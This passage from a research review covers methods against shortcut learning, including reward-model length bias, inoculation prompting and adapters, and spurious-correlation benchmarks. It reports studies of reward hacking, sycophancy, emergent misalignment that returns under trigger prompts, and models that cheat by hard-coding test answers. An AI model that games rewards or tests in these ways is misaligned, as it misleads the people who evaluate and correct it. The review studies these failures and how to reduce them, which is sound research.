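Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to reduce length bias in a reward model. They trained a main reward model with 7 billion parameters together with a bias-only model with 560 million. The bias-only model had a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, which obscures the meaning of the words but not how many there are. Only the main model supplied rewards during reinforcement learning.

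The new reward model helped only in part. One chatbot's responses averaged 513 tokens (words or word fragments) before reinforcement learning, 689 after training with an ordinary reward model and 586 after training with the new one. Human raters gave the chatbot trained with the new reward model a score of 57% against the one trained with the ordinary model, counting ties as half a win. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another.

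This method doesn't train the small model specifically to learn length, so the model's size matters, as it did for image classifiers. In a test of different sizes, a bias-only model with 560 million parameters picked the preferred response 56.4% of the time. One with 7.1 billion parameters did so 66.7% of the time, close to the main model's 67.5%, so it had probably learned much more than length.

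*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the second model with a second output. Two linear "heads" read the same internal representation, one producing a quality score and the other a length score, and the ranking loss above applies to their sum. Because the scores are added, this is a product of experts with a shared body. A penalty then decides which head gets the length information:

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

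where ρ is the correlation over a batch of responses. The penalty is lowest when the length score follows length perfectly and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. Another term keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles. Before reinforcement learning, the developer drops the length head.

This reduced one measure of rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar response lengths, both GPT-4 and a small group of students preferred the resulting chatbots to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. But where people had preferred the shorter response, the reward model's accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. Those pairs may be harder for other reasons. The penalty may also have missed part of the bias, because it measures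 correlation across responses to many requests, and that correlation can be near zero even if the model still favours the longer of two responses to the same request.

### What happened after length

Later methods cover more features, though most still need those features to be listed. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes successors that use MMD to penalise dependence or train on edited responses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the whole representation, not just the output, into a causal and a non-causal part, and reports less sensitivity to length and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes on particular neurons when the reward model is in use, without changing its training, but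 only for five biases chosen in advance, including length and bold text.

Newer reward models still have such biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where they scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, all five showed significant sycophancy, though the four newer ones showed much less than the oldest.

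Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token. Responses got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred without the length penalty. Length and confidence are both correlated with the reward scores, so when the penalty removes the benefit of length, the model learns to increase its reward by expressing more confidence instead.

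Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish this outcome from a real improvement, because the new bias appears only in responses the retrained model writes. They reviewed 30 published methods, and none came with the evidence needed to rule it out. A low correlation with length, such as the one for *ODIN*, therefore shows that the reward doesn't depend much on length in the test responses, but not that the chatbot has stopped exploiting shortcuts.

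### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

When developers fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller dataset), the example answers may contain something they don't want the model to learn. In October 2025, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues proposed the same remedy in two papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. They left the answers unchanged but edited the training prompts to include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour. They removed the instruction at test time.

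The instruction serves the same purpose as the bias-only model. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of a training answer a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt, but 95% after the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". The gradient on that word's logit is −0.99 in the first case and −0.05 in the second. Because the model already predicts Spanish when given the instruction, training should change its default language little.

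Tan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on maths answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model almost never showed one trait without the other. When the training prompts asked for Spanish and the test prompt asked for concise answers, 75% of its answers were in English capitals. With a plainer test prompt, the figure was only 35%. Asking for capitals during training worked better, and the model then answered in lower-case Spanish at least 96% of the time with either test prompt.

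### The ambiance experiment

Wichers and colleagues also tested inoculation on a spurious correlation in a classification task. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews on a scale from 0 to 4. Each prompt listed the topics the review mentioned, such as "food, service", to make the correlation easier to learn. They filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and all others had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. They averaged accuracy over the possible scores and trained at least ten models for each condition.

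Inoculation added a sentence to every training prompt, for example "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." On the reversed test data, with that sentence left out of the prompt, the inoculated models were much more accurate than both the original Llama model and models trained on the same reviews with an ordinary prompt. Training on data with the spurious correlation had lowered accuracy relative to training on data without it, and the best of six inoculation sentences recovered most of that loss. Even the worst of the six clearly beat training normally and telling the model at test time that scores range from 0 to 4 "regardless of category".

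Changing the prompt between training and test could by itself make a model less likely to repeat what it learned. To test this, Wichers and colleagues used sentences that named the wrong concept, claiming that reviews about food or shoe size have higher sentiment. These sentences worked much less well than ones about ambiance, so most of the benefit depends on describing the actual shortcut. Making clear that ambiance was one of the listed categories helped, but spelling out the exact scores made the results slightly worse. Inoculation also beat the alternatives in a second dataset, where food was the spurious concept and the prompts did not list the topics.

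The sentences that most strongly made the untrained model follow the shortcut also worked best as inoculation, with a correlation of 0.90. Wichers and colleagues explain this with a rough formula. If training brings the trait up to its level in the training data, then, measured without the instruction,

change in the trait = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

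where k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the training answers are sycophantic, that the model is sycophantic 10% of the time by default and 60% of the time when told to be, and that k is 1. Ordinary training would raise sycophancy to 80%, while inoculation would raise it only from 10% to 30%. An instruction that already produced 80% would prevent any increase. In tests on 32 combinations of training data, instruction and trait, k was usually close to 1.

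The formula also predicts that the method can keep a model from learning useful traits. In one test, the training answers were both playful and empathetic, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the empathy. Asking for playful answers during training prevented it from learning either trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. A bias-only model that has learned part of the core feature causes the same problem.

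Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well inoculation works. In a test on sycophancy in maths, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Preliminary experiments on two other tasks suggested that inoculation also weakens with longer training.

### Related prompts bring the behaviour back

When Wichers and colleagues put a sentence about ambiance back into the test prompt, the inoculated models relied on the shortcut more, so the models had kept the association after the instruction was removed.

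For an ambiance shortcut this may be harmless, since few users would type such a sentence. It matters more for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". But the bad behaviour returned when the test prompt was "You are evil". It also returned to some degree with "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code", although neither sentence asks for malice.

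Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied such hidden triggers in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). One of their datasets could lead models to identify as Hitler. They inoculated against this with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. No model then identified as Hitler without a system prompt (a general instruction that precedes the user's message), but the rate was 90% when the inoculation instruction was present. After a different inoculation, an apparently harmless request to adopt an "HHH" (helpful, honest and harmless) character significantly increased misaligned answers.

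The wording of a prompt does not predict very well whether it will act as a trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the model's internal state is a better predictor. Prompts brought back more of the behaviour when they put the model into a state similar to its state during inoculated training. This is a correlation, measured for two behaviours in one family of models.

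Mixing in clean examples can make the trigger narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) pairs such examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negated versions of the instruction, so that the model associates the unwanted trait only with the instruction itself. Replacing the plain instruction with an unusual token is not enough by itself to keep the trigger narrow. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked bad training documents with a special "quarantine" token, but the ordinary word "quarantine" in a test prompt still raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and "simulation" raised it to 0.43.

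### Inoculation adapters

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, move the unwanted trait from the prompt into a removable set of weights. They use LoRA adapters, which change a large weight matrix W by adding the product of two much smaller matrices. The procedure has three stages:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. These can come from an unrelated dataset.
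2. Freeze that adapter, attach a new task adapter, and train the task adapter on data that contain both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter alone.

During the second stage, the model uses W plus the inoculation adapter and the task adapter. The unwanted trait is already present, so learning it would do little to reduce the task adapter's loss. In most of the experiments, the loss at the start of this stage was lower than in ordinary training, which fits that explanation.

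An adapter can also help where no prompt would. Inoculation prompting needs an instruction the model can and will follow, and Riché and colleagues tested three cases in which the model doesn't reliably do so. In the first, a model learned from French answers written in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. The aim was to teach French but not the cipher, which the model couldn't produce on request. The second case was hate speech, which the model refused to write. The third was sycophancy in a base model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions reliably. Prompts did poorly in all three cases. Adapters were among the best methods each time, and in the third case they were the only ones that reduced sycophancy.

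The adapter has to contain the right trait. A random adapter of the same size gave the same result as ordinary training, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped less than the correct one. The unrelated-trait adapter still suppressed both the wanted and the unwanted trait somewhat, so part of the effect may come from the model tying whatever it learns to the presence of any adapter.

Riché and colleagues looked for unintended triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompting had created them. They tested prompts that negated the inoculation instruction, copied its sentence structure, reused its keywords in a harmless sense or mentioned the subject of the training data. After inoculation prompting, all four kinds could bring the unwanted trait back. After training with the basic adapter, none raised the trait above its level in the original model. An automated search for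 harmful prompts also found no new triggers, though the researchers call this weak evidence. Direct requests for the trait still produced it. They also did so to a lesser extent after training on clean data, so fine-tuning may just have weakened the model's refusals.

Across nine experiments, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Versions that learn when to turn the adapter down kept more of the wanted traits, but they suppressed the unwanted ones less and allowed more triggers. The confidence intervals were wide. Africa and Holmes (2026) got a worse result in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, using three newer models and data that mixed reckless advice about extreme sports with useful historical background. The adapter made the inoculation instruction a weaker trigger in two of the three models, but it erased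 the historical background.

### Which parts of the ensemble argument still apply

The argument about gradients applies to all these methods. The developer must still be able to describe or demonstrate the shortcut, though a vague description can be enough. Tan and colleagues blocked a hidden trigger in a dataset with an instruction that referred only to "an unusual token" and didn't specify the token or which examples contained it.

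Inoculation may depend less on exceptions to the shortcut than a product of experts does. Every review in the ambiance data followed the shortcut, but the shortcut indicated only whether the score was high or low, so the model still had to learn the exact score. Pretraining also teaches a language model a lot about sentiment. In another dataset, every program cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test, yet with two of the four inoculation instructions, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than the original model. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the cheating examples still taught the model correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

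The derivation of the product of experts from Bayes' rule does not carry over to prompts and adapters. It requires two separate predictions that can be multiplied, as the two heads of *ODIN* allow. An instruction changes the computation of the whole network, and an adapter's effects pass through later nonlinear layers, so removing either one does not remove a separate factor from the prediction. The remaining model could still depend on what was removed, much as the main model in an ensemble can learn to cancel a bias and keep doing so after the bias is gone.

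The biggest difference is that discarding a bias-only model deletes the parameters that learned the shortcut, even if the main model can still represent it, while deleting an instruction deletes no parameters. Africa and Holmes tried to address this by training a new token to stand for the unwanted trait, using it as the inoculation instruction, and removing it from the model's vocabulary before deployment so that no user could type it. In one test, typing the English description of the trait produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after inoculation with an English instruction and clean examples, but 0.1% after inoculation with the token. They conclude that the trait is hidden rather than deleted. In two of three models, an attacker with access to the weights could restore much of it by searching for prompts. The method also failed on sycophancy and harassment.

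They compared the inoculation token with GRAFT, which sends the updates from flagged examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. This is closer to discarding a bias-only model. On the hard-coding task, the Gemma model still cheated on request 73.7% of the time after inoculation with the token and 2.4% of the time after GRAFT, but GRAFT also reduced the share of correct programs from 62.8% to 32.3%. With the token, OLMo cheated on request 10.4% of the time and 55.6% of its programs were correct. With GRAFT, those figures were 5.0% and 49.9%.

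## How well do the methods do on benchmarks?

Researchers have compared most of these methods on the same few datasets. On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, they measure worst-group accuracy. On the coloured digits, HANS and VQA-CP, they measure accuracy after a correlation has changed. Researchers decided in advance what counts as the shortcut in each dataset, so the scores measure only how well a method avoids that shortcut.

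### How the test sets are built

| Dataset | Training examples | Label | Presumed shortcut | Link between them in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Waterbird or landbird | Background | The background matches 95% of each kind of bird |
| CelebA | 162,770 | Blond or not | Gender | 24% of women and 2% of men are blond |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Negation word in the hypothesis | 76% of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others |
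| CivilComments | 269,038 | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 16% of comments with a mention are toxic, compared with 8% of the others |

Sagawa and colleagues chose the groups for the first three datasets. They made the Waterbirds pictures by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests from another. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird appears on water and half on land, because there would otherwise be too few pictures of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

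The CelebA benchmark uses hair colour and gender labels that came with the photographs. Gender is an odd shortcut here because most of the women, like most of the men, aren't blond. The best guess from gender alone is therefore always "not blond", which is right 85% of the time. Gender can still mislead a network by making it less likely to classify a man as blond.

For MultiNLI, the shortcut is negation, which earlier work found to signal contradiction. The list of negation words is "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". It omits "not", so a hypothesis whose only negation is "not" counts as having none. Only 7% of the training hypotheses contain a listed word.

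Comments in CivilComments are labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and for mentions of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim. Combining each identity with each toxicity label gives 16 overlapping groups, and the score is the lowest accuracy on any group. As noted earlier, the argument for calling the correlation between identity mentions and toxicity a shortcut depends more on harm than on poor generalisation.

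Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST so that colour is a shortcut. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then made colour match the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports 30,000 pictures in each training environment and 10,000 in the test set. Because of the flipped labels, a model that ignores colour can be right at most 75% of the time, and a network trained on greyscale pictures reached 73.0%. Other papers use the same name for different data, such as the five-class version in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026).

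In HANS, the shortcut is the word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues suspected models of using. In VQA-CP, the shortcut is to give the most common training answer for each type of question, and the designers made those answers rare in the test set.

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

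minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss on the training examples in g)

The algorithm gives each group a weight. For each training example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network by an amount proportional to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain influence. With four equally weighted groups and η = 0.1, an example with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight from 0.25 to 0.29, while one with a loss of 0.1 barely changes it.

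Group DRO stops working when the network memorises the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. With ordinary settings, it reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but only 41.1% on CelebA, where standard training scored the same. A strong ℓ2 penalty raised these figures to 84.6% and 86.7%, though it made standard training worse on both datasets. The penalty prevents the network from fitting every training example, and group DRO then prevents the errors from all falling in the rare groups.

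Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the labels don't have to be perfect. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with these groups and 86.7% with the correct ones. Standard training with the same penalty reached 37.8%.

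### Retraining only the last layer

Another method, which needs less computation, is based on the possibility that a network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this possibility on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A network trained in the standard way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures, but 93.7% when a grey background replaced the scenery. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds got 95.5%. Even when every training picture had a background that matched the bird, the network reached 94% on grey backgrounds.

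Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores.
3. Fit a new last layer on held-out data in which all groups are equally common, with a penalty that lets it drop irrelevant features.

The table shows worst-group accuracy as Kirichenko and colleagues report it.

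| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data, for fitting the last layer and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

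Last-layer retraining roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, even though it needs far fewer group labels. It lowers average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned a lot about birds before training on Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining, using pictures that stack a handwritten digit on top of a harder image. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, a network with a new last layer could classify the harder image almost as well as a network trained only on the harder images. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but less well if it was a photograph of a car or truck. That last case is close to Shah and colleagues' experiment,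 in which networks did not use the photographs at all.

Retraining only the last layer can also be too weak to remove a shortcut. Image networks often classify by texture when texture and shape disagree. A standard ImageNet network classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

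### Simple balancing does nearly as well

The scores for Just Train Twice and group DRO in the table mostly match those in the original papers, whose teams tuned the methods differently. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer comparison by trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and repeating each combination five times.

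They also included some very simple methods. Subsampling discards examples at random until all groups are the same size. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples from each group equally often. Either way, the background no longer predicts the kind of bird. Without group labels, you can balance the classes instead.

The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. For one column, the researchers chose the settings using worst-group accuracy on validation data. For the other, they used average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels.

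| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned on worst-group accuracy | Tuned on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

When the methods were tuned equally, Just Train Twice was hardly better than standard training and slightly worse than balancing the classes. On CelebA, standard training reached 79.7%, compared with 46.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' table, so much of the apparent gain from specialised methods on that dataset came from comparing them with a poorly tuned baseline.

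Group DRO's lead over subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the next best method scored 69.6%. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling discards all but about 9,100 of MultiNLI's 206,175 examples, which is a lot of data to lose to break a correlation that involves only 7% of the hypotheses.

On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves just 224 pictures, and a pretrained network fine-tuned on them had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards.

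Methods that use environments have shown little or no advantage over a strong standard-training baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed and used it to compare standard training with eight alternatives, including IRM, group DRO and an MMD penalty. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, each time leaving out one environment for testing. No method beat standard training by more than one percentage point on average, regardless of how they chose the settings. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%.

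Most of these collections test whether a model trained on, say, photographs and paintings can classify sketches. They don't reverse a particular shortcut, so a method that doesn't help on them could still work against a known spurious correlation. The coloured digits do reverse one, and the result on them depended on the tuning data.

### What the tuning data give away

On the coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8% and standard training 52.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on held-out data from the training environments. With settings chosen on data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. These are averages over three runs, each with a different environment left out of training for testing. IRM did better only when the tuning data had the same correlation as the test data, which a developer preparing for unknown conditions doesn't have. Gulrajani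 and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a way to choose its settings is incomplete.

Methods for unknown shortcuts also depend on group labels. Just Train Twice, for example, needs them in the validation data to choose its settings. Zheng and colleagues write that such methods still need these labels "to specify which biases to address". The search over settings picks the model that relies least on the labelled shortcut, so it would not select against a second shortcut in the training data that nobody had labelled.

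A validation set without group labels can still show that a model relies on a shortcut. Half of each kind of bird in the Waterbirds validation set is on the "wrong" background, so the set should contain roughly 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the much larger training set. A model that relies on the background therefore does badly on this set. Sagawa and colleagues say they balanced it on purpose, to get stable settings for their comparison, and that tuning would probably be harder with an ordinary validation set.

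This may explain a result in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 methods on 12 datasets. Without group labels, last-layer retraining can balance only the classes. It still reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, close to its score with group labels, but only 73.7% on CelebA, whose validation set was not balanced. It would also explain why, in the ShortcutProbe experiments, retraining the last layer on held-out Waterbirds images with ordinary class labels was enough to reach 90.3%.

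Yang and colleagues' partial solution is to tune on the accuracy of the worst class. When they used this measure to choose when to stop training, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below the best possible choice across six datasets. With overall accuracy, the gap was 15.0 points. On CelebA, the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing.

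Worst-class accuracy probably tracks worst-group accuracy because the worst group often belongs to the class with the lowest accuracy. Blond men and waterbirds on land, for example, both belong to the rarer class in their datasets. Worst-class accuracy would be a much weaker sign of a shortcut that hurt every class equally.

With this kind of tuning and no group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged over all 12 datasets was 59.9% for standard training, 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 52.9% for learning from failure. Last-layer retraining did best, with 66.2%. These figures are more realistic than those in the original papers for a developer who doesn't know the shortcut.

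### Benchmarks that disagree

The ranking of methods depends on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used the worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues to calculate how strongly the methods' scores correlated between each pair of datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts. For example, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

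Bell and colleagues then asked which benchmarks measure what they should, and set three conditions:

- Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- Benchmarks where the shortcut causes similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly.

For the last condition, they measured the difficulty caused by the shortcut as

K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | standard model)]

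Both models have the same design, but the reweighted one gives more weight to examples from small groups. If K is high, discouraging the shortcut helps a lot on the worst group. In a check on Waterbirds, adding noise to the background made it less useful as a shortcut and lowered K, while strengthening the correlation raised K.

CelebA had a K of 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and NICO++ −0.47. Poor performance on NICO++ therefore seems to have other causes, which makes its disagreement with Waterbirds less surprising. One cause may be that some combinations of object and context in NICO++ have no training examples, as Yang and colleagues' data show. Across their datasets, rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where spurious correlations were the main problem, but lowered it by 0.4 points where the test set contained attributes missing from training.

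ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on backgrounds, failed all three conditions. Standard training did about equally well on all its groups, and the methods' scores were close together. MultiNLI failed the last condition, but this result is less certain because its K comes from BERT, while the values for the image datasets come from a ResNet. Bell and colleagues say that such values aren't comparable.

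They also tested choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating its K, finding the benchmark with the closest K and using the method that did best there. This gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets, where it beat the method with the highest average over all benchmarks by 0.2 to 2.2 points. These gains are small, and calculating K requires group labels, so the rule can't be used when the shortcut is unknown. Reweighting, resampling and group DRO were among the methods that did consistently well across benchmarks, which supports trying simple balancing first.

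Bell and colleagues object to CelebA for a different reason: its gender labels are binary and come from outside annotators. They think researchers should stop using it as a benchmark.

A model with high worst-group accuracy can still produce many false positives. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right. Suppose a model recognises 88% of the 1,387 blond men in CelebA's training set but also calls 10% of the 66,874 other men blond. Only about 15% of the men it calls blond would actually be blond. In medical diagnosis, such low precision could mean many false alarms.

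### Newer and larger models

Recent papers still use much the same tests. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) evaluates its method on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, MultiNLI and two other datasets, with a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses a ResNet-50 or a smaller network for all five of its datasets. ResNet-50 and BERT date from the 2010s and are far smaller than current models, so even new results on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how the methods would work at scale.

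Some evidence suggests that pretraining on more data helps by itself. Yang and colleagues compared image networks pretrained on the standard version of ImageNet, a larger version and a still larger collection, and found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently and significantly with each step. Among architectures, vision transformers did better than ResNets on some datasets and worse on others, and newer language models had no clear advantage over BERT. These comparisons are from 2023 and don't include models of today's size.

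Worst-group accuracy is also hard to measure for large language models. These benchmarks rely on knowing which correlations the training data contain and which combinations are rare, but nobody can sort a large language model's training text into groups like waterbirds on land. Tests of newer systems therefore tend to start from a suspected cue and change it at test time, as HANS does. The tests of robots and of sycophancy in reward models described earlier both do this.

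Tests like these can show that a large model relies on a particular cue, including one it learned in pretraining. But they don't compare training methods, so they can't show whether group DRO or last-layer retraining would still beat simple balancing in a much larger model.
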